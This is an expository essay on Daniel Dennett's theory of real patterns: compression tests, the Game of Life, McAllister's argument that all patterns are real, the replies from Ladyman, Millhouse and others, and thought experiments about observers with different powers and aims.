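# How real patterns depend on the observer's noise tolerance, resources and interests

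## What a real pattern is, and how it depends on the observer

Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, and whether both can be right that their patterns are real is a question for both metaphysics and information theory. The question arises for beliefs, species, voices and the pressure of a gas, which people talk about every day but no inventory of particles would list. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed what he called mild realism, a position between the two that philosophers have often assumed to be the only options, that such things exist outright or that they do not exist at all. On his account, beliefs are real in the way that patterns are, and a pattern is real because describing it saves information. Dennett was concerned with the mind, but others have taken the idea much further. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive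 construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) mentions applications to ordinary objects and to the relations between scientific theories.

Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centers of gravity. Some critics objected because they thought centers of gravity were obviously fictions, and others because they thought them obviously real. He answers with a joke example, "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as any center of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. Dennett thinks this is the difference that should interest people who ask what is real.

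### Six frames and a test

To make the idea exact, Dennett had a computer print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, so that a clean frame would show five black squares with white gaps between them. He calls this pattern bar code. The program also added noise by corrupting some of the dots. The reprint of the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008) lists the noise levels in frames A to F as 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 percent. In frame D the squares are almost perfect. In frame F each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and nobody can see any squares.

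To decide whether bar code is really there in the noisy frames, Dennett asks how short a message can convey each frame. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, here whether a given dot is black. Sending the answer for every dot in turn, which he calls sending the bit map, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Frame D allows a shorter message, which describes ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, and then lists the positions of about nine exceptions. The message grows with the number of exceptions, and for frame F it is on average slightly longer than the bit map. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map.

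In a footnote, Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that could handle any frame of 900 dots. This rules out naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because a system with a separate name for every possible frame needs names up to 900 bits long.

The test relies on a definition of randomness by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the string. A string is random if that program is about as long as the string itself. Most strings are random in this sense, and *Representation and Measure of Structural Information* (2007) concludes that a bitmap picked blindly from all possible bitmaps is almost always white noise. Its definition of pattern is stricter than Dennett's because it requires a complexity much smaller than the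 string's length, while Dennett accepts any reduction. Entropy is the related measure for a source that produces symbols with known probabilities. It is the average number of bits per symbol that the best possible code needs, which is one bit for each toss of a fair coin and about 0.08 for a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100.

No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so Gładziejewski uses a sum that can be calculated, the length of a rule plus the number of bits needed to correct its errors. He takes the string 0110111001101110 and, for simplicity, counts one bit for each digit that a rule gets wrong. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits for the rule and 10 for the errors. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 plus 2. Copying the string out takes 16. He prefers the rule with the total of 10, but the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits and needs no corrections.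 The slip doesn't harm his argument, and it illustrates Dennett's test well, because the shorter description existed and the pattern was real whether or not anyone had considered it.

### Noise and the two bettors

So far the message has had to reproduce the frame exactly, but people often want less than that. Dennett describes three attitudes toward noise. Someone who must reproduce frame A dot for dot will describe it as bar code with a list of exceptions. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, will call it bar code with 25 percent noise. For that person, frames A and C show the same pattern, even though someone looking carefully could tell them apart. Others ignore the noise and call the frame bar code. Dennett took the second attitude himself when he included a sentence full of misspellings to make a point about copy-editing. He needed his printer to keep the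 sentence misspelled, though different misspellings would have done as well.

The test runs into difficulty once it allows inexact copies. "Half the dots are black, at random" is a true and very short description of frame F, so even pure noise then has a description shorter than the bit map. *Computational Mechanics* makes the same observation about coin tosses, which anyone can model by tossing another coin. It uses a different baseline, under which a method of prediction captures a pattern if it is more accurate than treating the data points as unrelated to one another. Bar code passes that test in frame E and fails it in frame F. But the baseline does not fix how faithful a copy has to be, so the observer has to supply that standard.

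The program made the frames by starting with bar code and adding noise. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, argues that Dennett's analogy needs the reverse order. The frames come first, with noise already in them, like hiss in a sound recording, and the pattern is an idealization that an observer sees in them. Dennett also printed frames by a nearly opposite process. He scattered black dots around evenly spaced centers, then repeatedly applied a majority rule to neighboring dots until edges appeared. The result looks like bar code with some edges slightly out of place. Dennett thinks an observer who knows all this can still reasonably ignore the difference and describe the data as bar code.

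In Dennett's best-known illustration, two people bet on the next dot in a series using different patterns, both of which Dennett counts as real. Jones uses bar code as it appears in frame E and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's rule is longer and takes more work to apply, but it fails only 5 percent of the time, so Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich. Either of them can earn more, depending on how quickly they bet. At even odds and one dollar a bet, Jones gains about 34 cents on average and Brown 90 cents, so Jones comes out ahead if he can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one.

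Brown has some reason to complain here, since his description includes Jones's and adds to it, and anyone with time to spare would choose it. In Dennett's harder case, neither description contains the other. Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behavior well over the long run, but they disagree on occasions that matter a great deal, such as when Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Each treats his own wrong predictions as noise, and neither can improve his scheme by studying the other's successes. If Ella does kill herself, events in her brain just beforehand would favor Brown, but anyone who consults them is no longer describing her in terms of beliefs. Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which scheme gives her real beliefs, and that the choice would be "up to the observer".

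This argues only that two rival interpretations could remain equally successful. Dennett stipulates that the two records of success contain no further pattern that would let either man improve, and he gives no real example of such a pair. He concedes that in many cases one rival will eventually extend better to new evidence. How much freedom observers really have depends on how often such ties last, which we can't learn from the story of Ella.

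This freedom has a limit. People have grown rich by selling astrology's elaborate system of patterns, but no one has grown rich by betting on them. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (2020), *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*, Dennett said that a pattern is real if someone can make money betting on it. Some critics reply that such tests still count every pattern in the data as real.

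### Levels of description in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how the same world can support several descriptions. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, that changes in ticks. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbors on will be on at the next tick. A cell with exactly two stays as it is. Every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the whole grid without error for as many ticks as they have the patience to work out.

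Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. The glider is a group of five cells that changes shape over four ticks and then reappears one square away along the diagonal. Cells cannot move, but an observer who says that a glider is traveling southeast is describing the grid in terms of things that persist and travel. This saves players work, because they can use facts about these things without computing a single cell. For instance, they know that a configuration called an eater usually destroys a glider in four ticks, though stray debris can break up either one.

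Moving from cells to gliders is a case of coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed states as one by ignoring the differences between them. Gładziejewski's example of such compression is the pressure of a gas, a single value that stands in for the motions of an enormous number of molecules.

The Game of Life can also be described at much higher levels. In principle, one can combine gliders and eaters into a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometers across at one millimeter per cell. Suppose the machine is playing chess against itself and someone wants to predict what it will do next. Working from the cells means following a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly a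 billion billion updates. Working from the machine's symbols and internal states is far quicker. It is quicker still to work out White's best move and then translate it back into the stream of gliders that should emerge.

Each higher level of description adds ways for a prediction to fail. A prediction from the rules of chess fails if the program plays badly, and any prediction above the level of cells fails if debris wrecks the machine. Dennett calls prediction from beliefs and goals the intentional stance. He considers it less accurate than prediction from a system's design, which is itself less accurate than prediction from physical detail. But the more accurate methods usually require an infeasible amount of computation and are hard to transfer from one system to another. He thinks the same is true of human behavior, where anyone can predict that a person will duck a flying brick, but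 never by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

*Computational Mechanics* describes Dennett's idea of a higher level as a large reduction in complexity for a small loss of accuracy. How good this trade-off is depends on the state of the grid as well as on the observer. On a grid full of debris, gliders would rarely survive long enough for the word "glider" to be useful.

### Noise tolerance, resources and interests

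According to Dennett, whether an observer prefers the compact pattern or the accurate one depends on how quickly the observer can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous errors are, and how much effort the observer can put in. Dennett mentions these considerations together, but they are easier to follow separately because any of them can change while the rest stay fixed.

Noise tolerance is the amount of error an observer accepts in return for a simpler description. For example, biologists sometimes speak of a single gene "for" an inherited trait, a description that is short but often wrong. A plant breeder who can throw away the plants that don't turn out as predicted may accept this description, while a doctor advising a family may not, even though both want to predict which traits offspring will inherit.

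Resources are the time, memory and data that an observer has for finding and using a pattern. Engineers use Newton's mechanics rather than Einstein's in most everyday work because the calculations are easier. If computation required no resources, the same engineers with the same aims would have no reason to use Newton's approximation.

Interests are what an observer wants to predict or achieve, and they determine which errors matter. In an example Dennett borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground full of ants. If the bird misjudges where one insect is, it misses a meal, but the same error makes no difference to the anteater. The anteater would have no reason to follow each ant even if it had a much bigger brain.

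An observer's noise tolerance, resources and interests affect one another. An observer short of time will tolerate more error, and one for whom a certain mistake is fatal will devote a lot of resources to avoiding it. People seldom make these choices deliberately. Dennett argues that evolution has built most of them into the sense organs and that culture has added others. Together, he argues, they have produced what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the manifest image, the world as common sense describes it. If so, our everyday ontology, the objects and categories we use to describe things, depends a good deal on what our ancestors had the resources to notice.

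Philosophers differ over whether usefulness to the observer belongs in the definition of a real pattern. Gładziejewski treats whether a description compresses the data, and by how much, as a mathematical fact, separate from the question of which compression suits a given observer. *Everett and Structure*, a work on quantum mechanics that coined the name "Dennett's criterion", makes usefulness part of the definition: a pattern is real insofar as theories that include it explain and predict well. On Gładziejewski's version, Jones and Brown can disagree only about what is worth using, not about what is real. They could disagree about what is real under the definition in *Everett and Structure*, unless what counts as a good explanation is the same for every observer.

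### Patterns that nobody has found

Dennett writes that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists "whether or not anyone can concoct it". But two pages earlier he finds something self-contradictory in the phrase "indiscernible pattern", because a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. The two remarks conflict in the case of frame F. No viewer can see bar code in it, and mentioning bar code doesn't shorten its description. Yet a short program generated its pseudorandom noise, so a short description of the frame does exist.

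The philosopher John Haugeland charged Dennett with wavering between patterns as things that someone can recognize and patterns as objective features of the data. Dennett replied in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993) that the definition of randomness unites the two, because any sequence that is not random has a pattern that some observer could in principle recognize. The possible observers extend up to a "maximal observer", the whole universe considered as a single observer. By recognizing, Dennett means only telling things apart and reacting to them differently.

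The reply is consistent, but it gives the observer very little role. If anything up to the entire universe can count as the observer, then "recognizable in principle" adds nothing to "compressible", and what is real no longer depends on who is looking. Which real patterns can be found and used still depends on the observer. Expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both boards equally hard. The regularities of the real position were there for the novices too. On this reading, two observers can both be right to call different patterns real, and either is wrong only if they insist that the other's pattern is an illusion.

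The gap between the patterns that exist and the patterns anyone uses mattered mostly to philosophers as long as all the observers were people, with much the same eyes, memories and needs. An AI system with far greater resources could predict successfully from what people discard as noise, as Brown does from what Jones discards. Dennett told Carroll that neuroscientists had already trained programs on brain scans to predict what a person would do ten seconds later, but that the same methods also turn up many patterns that predict nothing. The practical worry is that people instruct and check AI systems in words that stand for human patterns, and those words may fit poorly if a system relies on different patterns.

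Researchers disagree about how far current neural networks have the patterns that people attribute to them. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that linguistic structure is a real pattern in both human minds and neural networks, even if neither contains a circuit dedicated to it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) is more cautious about OthelloGPT, a network that was trained on moves from the board game Othello and seemed to have formed a compact internal model of the game. This apparent model may be only a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict legal moves.

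## The argument that every pattern is real, and the replies

Dennett's test is useful only if some patterns fail it. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no acceptable test can separate patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that don't, and therefore that if any pattern is real, all of them are. If so, two observers who find different patterns in the same data are always both right, and they can disagree only about which patterns are worth using.

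The chapter belongs to a volume of essays on Dennett's paper. Dennett had planned to answer every chapter but died unexpectedly, as the co-editor Tyler Millhouse explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). The replies therefore have to come from other philosophers. Several had already responded to much the same position, which McAllister defended in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010).

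### One series split three ways

McAllister treats data as the sum of a pattern and noise. Given a list of measurements, anyone can write down any second list of the same length, call it the pattern, and subtract it from the first to get the noise. There are therefore infinitely many ways to split the data, each with its own amount of noise.

Suppose someone measures the water level in a harbor every morning and evening for four days and gets 3, 5, 3, 5, 5, 7, 5 and 7 feet. Here are three ways to split the readings.

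| Pattern | Values of the pattern | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 | −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Tide | 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6 | −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Digits of pi | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 0, +4, −1, +4, 0, −2, +3, +1 |

A weather forecaster sees that the water rose two feet when the wind changed on the third day and treats the daily tidal swing as noise, while someone studying tides treats the two-foot rise as noise.

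Scientists routinely split data like this. In McAllister's main example, oceanographers find several patterns in one set of sea-surface heights. The Earth's rotation makes the sea about 20 kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven gravity makes it about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and differences in water density produce local variations, such as the 0.2-meter difference in height between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Scientists can also find evidence in what others treated as noise. Astronomers who studied starlight ignored the lines that ozone in the atmosphere left in their spectra, and Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to work out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

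These cases show that one dataset can contain several real patterns, which Dennett accepted. To conclude that every pattern is real, McAllister also needs the third row of the table. He argues that because the world causes the whole of every measurement, it must also cause any part into which someone divides it. This doesn't follow, because a measurement can be divided into parts that nothing in the world produced. The sixth reading, 7, equals 9 minus 2, but the wind and the tide fully explain the 7, and nothing in the harbor has to produce the 9.

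McAllister can still challenge his opponents to state what is wrong with the pi row. He says they can't assume that we already know which structures the world contains, since patterns are supposed to be our evidence for those structures. He also rules out answers that depend on our interests or conventions, such as "the noise must be below 10 percent".

McAllister argues that prediction and compression both fail to meet these conditions. A pattern predicts well if it fits new data at least as closely as it fitted the old data. But a pattern that fits the new data less closely is still there at a higher noise level, and he sees no reason why any particular noise level should separate real patterns from unreal ones. How much a pattern compresses the data depends on what else affects the data. If large waves had been rocking the harbor gauge, mentioning the tide might not have shortened the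 description of the readings, and an irrelevant pattern might have shortened it by chance, even though the tide was just as strong.

Compression distinguishes patterns better than McAllister allows. The harbor readings take only three values, and a code suited to how often each occurs needs 12 bits for all eight readings. The remainder needs 8 bits after subtracting the tide but 20 after subtracting pi, so using pi means it takes more bits to describe the data. (These figures leave out the bits needed to state the pattern and the code, which would matter little in a long record.) The line between saving bits and wasting them is not an arbitrary threshold like 10 percent. The waves show that a real tide can be invisible in one set of data, which Dennett can accept because his definition concerns patterns in particular data. A longer record would normally reveal the tide again, because small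 savings add up, while a lucky fit would not last.

### The best possible observer

James Ladyman and Don Ross developed Dennett's idea into a general theory of what exists in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They wanted to avoid admitting too many real patterns, and they did not want reality to vary with an observer's noise tolerance. By their definition, a real pattern must be projectible, which means that it supports calculations about unobserved cases. It must also carry information in a form that takes less computation than the bit map, and it must not be redundant. A pattern is redundant if a physically possible device could get the same results from another real pattern with less computation. They measure computation by logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to print it.

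The phrase "physically possible device" replaces the actual observer with the best one that physics allows. A pattern too complicated for any human is real if such a device could use it, and a pattern that people can't do without is not real if the device could get all the same results another way with fewer resources. This observer is more limited than Dennett's "maximal observer", which was the entire universe. The definition refers to perspectives because, as Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up*, any user of a theory is part of the world, can't include a complete description of itself in its own model, and needs some channel through which to receive information.

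The change removes the dependence on human resources, but the definition now depends partly on physics, which determines what the best observer can do. McAllister objects that this uses current science to decide what is real, which violates his first condition. But Ladyman has no reason to accept that condition, because he thinks the task of metaphysics is to work out how the sciences fit together, which has to start from what they have found.

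Noise tolerance is harder to remove. Ladyman himself says that the real patterns of science allow only an approximate or probabilistic recovery of the underlying behavior. The ideal gas laws describe a gas with three quantities, while its full state involves about 10²³. Even the best possible observer needs a standard for how close an approximation has to be. Purposes raise a similar worry. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a body a particle if the distances between its parts don't matter to the investigation, so even a planet can be one. Ladyman replies that the world determines what works, since classical mechanics is useless for electrons. That's true, but a description works or fails only once someone has chosen what to use it for. Treating the Earth as a particle works well for predicting its orbit but doesn't help predict earthquakes.

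### Which patterns are redundant

The ban on redundant patterns is meant to prevent the explosion. McAllister thinks it allows only one real pattern in any dataset, because the most economical description disqualifies all the others. Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, think by contrast that it allows far too many. They read the rule as excluding a pattern only if the entire dataset follows from a simpler one. The rule would then exclude neither the wind nor the tide, because neither alone is enough to reconstruct the harbor readings.

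Suñé and Martínez restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity instead of logical depth. They write K(D) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset D, and K(D|P) for the length of the shortest program that prints D when given P as input. P carries information about D if K(D|P) is smaller than K(D).

Their counterexample starts with three random strings of 200 megabytes each. They join these into one 600-megabyte string and write it twice to make a 1,200-megabyte dataset. The shortest program for the dataset is about 600 megabytes long, because it can store the joined string once and print it twice. The first of the three strings is clearly a pattern in the dataset, and a program that receives it as an input needs only about 400 megabytes more. They then add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to the end of that first string. The padded string is just as informative about the dataset,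 and no simpler string is enough to reconstruct the whole, so it is real by Ladyman and Ross's definition. Anyone can produce more of these spurious patterns by adding different random digits, provided the padded string stays under 600 megabytes.

The alternative that Suñé and Martínez propose compares patterns by what they contribute. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that someone who has P gains nothing from having Q as well:

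K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset. The padded string is dispensable because the original 200 megabytes contribute everything the padded string does.

This measure works better for long random strings than for simple rules. A program can generate a simple pattern for itself, so receiving P as an input can't save much more than K(P) bits. Bar code has a very short program, so by this measure it carries almost no information about Dennett's frames, even frame D, where it matches nearly every dot.

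The definition also depends heavily on the words "at least one dataset". Suñé and Martínez concede that anyone can create a dataset in which a random string is real by writing the string out twice. They therefore require datasets to come from actual empirical research, but leave open exactly what qualifies. This gives researchers' interests a role again, since researchers decide what to measure and keep. In the DNA of the worm *C. elegans*, for example, clusters of the bases A and T recur about every ten bases and make up roughly a tenth of the genome. The spacing may be ten rather than twenty partly by accident, and a purely statistical method might discard the pattern as noise. Geneticists study it because the clusters seem to let inserted genes work in regions that would otherwise silence them.

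### How much interpretation a pattern needs

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, doubts that compression can support Dennett's conclusion. Dennett noticed that a high-level model is much simpler than a model of all the details, and he treated it as a compressed version of the system's detailed behavior. Millhouse accepts that data are compressible exactly when they contain a pattern, but argues that the way data scientists work undermines the link between compressibility and high-level models. A description can be simpler than the data without being a compressed version of them. A computer can restore the original from a compressed file, but nobody could recover a thousand coin tosses from their average, so the average is no evidence that the tosses contain a pattern.

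In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse proposed a different criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. An interpretation is a rule for translating the states of the system into the states of a model. The shorter the program that can do this faithfully, the more real the pattern. Suppose two computers sort the same lists by different methods. Their outputs are identical, so we can't tell from the outputs which computer uses which method. But a short program can translate a computer's internal states into the steps of the method it is running, while a program that translated them into the steps of the other method would have to do much of the sorting itself.

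The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a postdoctoral fellow, illustrates the criterion with a dead salmon. Researchers put the fish in an MRI scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They meant this as a warning against reading too much into brain scans. Millhouse's criterion counts this kind of over-interpretation against a pattern.

This answers the pi row well. A program that finds pi in the harbor readings needs a separate correction for almost every reading, so it keeps growing as the record grows, while a program that finds the tide does not. Millhouse also needs no threshold, because on his account reality comes in degrees. But someone still has to decide how faithful a translation must be. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, though for any two general-purpose programming languages the difference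 is at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. That difference is negligible for a large dataset, but it can reverse the order of two nearly equal patterns. Observers with different basic concepts could therefore disagree about close cases, though not about the tide and pi.

### Relations between levels

So far, a pattern has meant something found in a set of data. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024), the philosopher of physics who coined the name "Dennett's criterion", treats it as a relation between two descriptions of the same system. His example is a sealed box of fluid a few centimeters across. One description lists the position and velocity of each of the roughly 10²⁴ atoms in the box, using three numbers for each position and three for each velocity. The other describes a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place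 to place.

Wallace holds that the fluid is a pattern in the behavior of the atoms. Given certain assumptions about how the atoms start out, physicists can derive the equations of fluid dynamics, at least approximately, from the equations for atoms. He doesn't think the fluid is just all the atoms taken together, since the atoms are scattered through empty space and the fluid is continuous. Nor does he think it is a convenient fiction. Current physics derives atoms and electrons from something deeper, so by that reasoning they would be fictions too.

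McAllister's argument has much less force against patterns of this kind. Anyone can split a list of numbers however they like, but they can't make an arbitrary set of quantities obey its own equations without reference to the individual atoms. Whether a given set does so is a mathematical fact, and Wallace insists that there is nothing pragmatic about it. Usefulness matters when physicists put the mathematics into words. They can call density the basic property of a fluid and derive mass from it, or do the reverse, and the equations are the same either way. Wallace recommends whichever wording is most useful, so on his view what we say exists depends partly on us, although the structure we are describing does not.

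In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson (2021) offer two tests for which higher-level things a scientific realist should accept. The tests are meant to include viruses and gases but exclude the trout-turkey, an invented object made of one particular trout and one particular turkey, wherever the two animals are.

The first test is screening off. The motion of water molecules affects whether a kettle boils. But once we know that the water is at 100°C, further facts about the molecules make no difference. If A is the boiling, B the temperature and L the molecular detail, the test requires that

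P(A|L) > P(A) and P(A|B,L) ≈ P(A|B).

The details matter on their own, but hardly matter once B is known. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease, because it still matters whether the cholesterol is high-density or low-density.

The second test is novelty, which requires the higher-level relationship to differ in type from those beneath it. A pair of stars orbiting each other passes the first test, since their common center of mass is enough to calculate the pair's path around a black hole, but fails the second because the pair obeys the same law as each star. The tobacco mosaic virus passes both. It can mottle tobacco leaves, which its amino acids can't do separately, and knowing that the virus is active is enough to predict the mottling without knowing the state of each protein.

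Trout-turkeys fail the screening-off test. We can predict where one will be tomorrow only by tracking the trout and the turkey separately and combining the results. Franklin and Robertson ask whether some other creature might have a word for trout-turkeys and theories about how they evolve. They admit that the choice of variables raises the old problem of induction, but they think the trout-turkey would fail anyway, because a new word would not change how the two animals behave.

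The observer still has a role in choosing A. Temperature screens off the molecules for someone who wants to know whether the kettle will boil. It doesn't for someone who wants to know where a speck of dust in the water will drift next, because individual collisions push the speck. Both facts are objective, but which one matters depends on the person's interests. The sign "≈" also allows for some error. Franklin and Robertson let each science set its own standard for a good approximation. The mathematics of accepted error can make such a standard exact, but it doesn't determine which standard to use.

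### Everyday objects and the senses

People recognized cups and tigers long before science existed. Gładziejewski argues that the brain finds such objects by extracting patterns from sensory data. He relies on predictive coding, a method of compression that predicts a signal and records only the errors.

Some neuroscientists believe the brain works this way, and the idea is closely connected to Bayesian inference, in which

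P(M|D) ∝ P(M) × P(D|M).

The probability of a model given the data is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability it gives the data. If more probable things get shorter codes in the standard way, the model with the smallest combined length of rule and corrections is also the most probable. On this view, a cup is part of a compact model that predicts what we will see and feel. Gładziejewski uses this idea to defend ordinary objects against both philosophers who deny that anything has parts and those who think that any collection of things makes up a further object, and who would therefore have to accept the trout-turkey.

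His realism is limited. He holds that the brain's model describes how the causes of our sensations are related, and that this description could be correct even in scenarios skeptics imagine, such as a life spent in a simulation. He also assumes that predictive coding is literally what the brain does. Others regard it only as a useful way to model the brain, and he grants that his claim would be weaker if they are right.

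If everyday objects are patterns in sensory data, they depend on which senses a creature has. Two creatures with different senses might find different objects even if they had the same aims and unlimited computing power. Ladyman's partial remedy, which he calls triangulation, is that a real object shows up in more than one kind of measurement. The last doubters accepted atoms after very different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Similarly, the pattern of the harbor tide shows up both in the gauge readings and in records of the Moon's position. McAllister could reply that the digits of pi are present in the astronomical records too, if we allow enough noise. But the agreement between the Moon and the gauge needs an explanation, which the digits of pi don't provide.

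### What still depends on the observer

Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks critics who invent perverse patterns ask too much of a definition, because a bare definition of a pattern should not rule particular examples in or out. If she is right, McAllister may still be right that the definition admits everything, and the important task is to find out which patterns can do a particular job. Interests are then openly part of the account.

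The other replies reduce the observer's role without removing it. Resources no longer have to affect which patterns are real, only which ones an observer can find and use. Interests still affect what the observer chooses to measure and predict. Noise tolerance still matters too, because nearly all the patterns that are important in science are approximate. Two observers can therefore both be right about different patterns in the harbor, but an observer who claimed to find pi there would be wrong.

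We can't determine by argument alone how much room for difference this leaves. If only a few sets of variables both support predictions and screen off the details beneath them, observers with very different senses and aims might keep arriving at the same ones. If there are a great many such sets, two equally successful observers could have few concepts in common. Patterns that work very well for one kind of observer, but that another has never had a reason to look for, would help us decide between these possibilities. Trout-turkeys don't help, because they are useless to everyone.

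## Thought experiments about observers with other powers and aims

Beliefs are a better test case than trout-turkeys because people constantly use them to predict one another. Philosophers have imagined observers who could do without attributing beliefs, either because they are far more capable than people or because they want to know different things.

### Martians who need no shortcuts

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that anything is a believer if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behavior by treating it as rational. He does not count the lectern in his lecture room as a believer. We could correctly predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would do nothing, so giving it beliefs adds no predictive power. Treating people, animals and computers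 as rational, however, is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that this answer invites another objection. If being a believer means that observers need to attribute beliefs to you in order to predict you, then whether you are one depends on how clever the observers are. Dennett credits the objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians to whom people are as simple as a thermostat is to an engineer. They follow every particle on Wall Street and can work out days in advance which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without mentioning brokers or bids. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so we would seem to be believers only relative to observers as limited as we are.

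Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. The market would have carried on in the same way if he had used other fingers or other words, or if a different broker had placed the order. Martians who don't realize this have failed to see a real pattern, even though they have all the data. People can miss patterns in the same way on a small scale. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett points out that if someone rewrote the dots of frame B as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, we could hardly tell the result from a random series.

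The reply works against Martians who know only what will happen. More thorough Martians could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used a different finger or voice, and they would find the same effect on the market each time. To say what these cases have in common, they could list all the arrangements of particles, which would take an astronomical amount of space, or they could say that someone ordered the shares. The shorter description exists whether or not they care about length, so the pattern is real by Dennett's definition. It is also not redundant by the standard of Ladyman and Ross's best possible observer, since the Martians' method takes more computation than using the pattern. But the Martians have a reason to use the pattern only if they ask which changes would have made no difference. Otherwise, they can ignore beliefs and still predict everything correctly.

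*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a reason to speak of beliefs other than saving effort. On this view, concepts such as belief are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated, such as a phone call and a typed message that place the same order. A simple thermostat works its one switch the same way every time, so there is little to unify. Unlimited computing power would not make this kind of understanding worthless, though the Martians might not want it, and they might also refuse to accept its imprecision. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every possible state of the world.

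Dennett describes a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both listen as Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, learns that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success without such calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

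A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could have predicted the human's answer from physics too. Dennett agrees, but says the Martian would still be baffled that someone with no information about the car's route could correctly say where it would end up. The Martian could trace every particle involved and still see the match between the guess and the journey as a coincidence, even though it recurred in contest after contest. So even an observer who needs no shortcut has a reason to recognize one when others succeed by using it.

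Dennett also argues that the Martians must already have the concept of belief, because beings who theorize and communicate have to regard themselves as believers. He can't see why we would call a being intelligent if it had no use for observing, predicting or communicating. This is mostly a point about how to use the word "intelligent", since a being that predicted people perfectly and never spoke to anyone would still be an extremely powerful observer.

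### Anteaters, patients and oceans

Wimsatt's anteater has different aims rather than greater powers. It averages over a patch of ground, while the bird tracks single insects. Dennett suggests that "ant" is a mass term for anteaters, a word for stuff that comes in amounts, like "sand" or "water". If a bird and an anteater could talk, they might therefore seem to disagree about whether there are individual ants.

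The bird and the anteater needn't disagree. If the bird knows where 300 ants are on ten square meters of ground, it can work out that there are 30 per square meter. The anteater can't work backward from the average to the positions, because countless arrangements have the same average. The anteater has picked out one of the facts available to the bird, and it would be wrong only if it insisted that ants are not separate animals.

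Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that which scientific theory is best depends partly on our goals. We can't directly observe which higher-level things exist, so we rely on our best theories to find out. Two theories of the same subject could each be best for a different goal and yet have incompatible ontologies.

One of Danks's two cases uses simulated systems of causes and effects, in which a researcher combines raw measurements into a smaller set of variables. The variables that best predict an outcome from observation may differ from those that best predict the effect of an intervention. For example, a doctor might combine a patient's temperature and white-cell count into a score that predicts the time to recovery. Packing the patient in ice would improve the score without curing the infection. Grouping patients by the bacterium they carry would be more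 useful for choosing a treatment. Danks's other case is the division of the ocean into regions, where scientists can observe but can't yet intervene directly.

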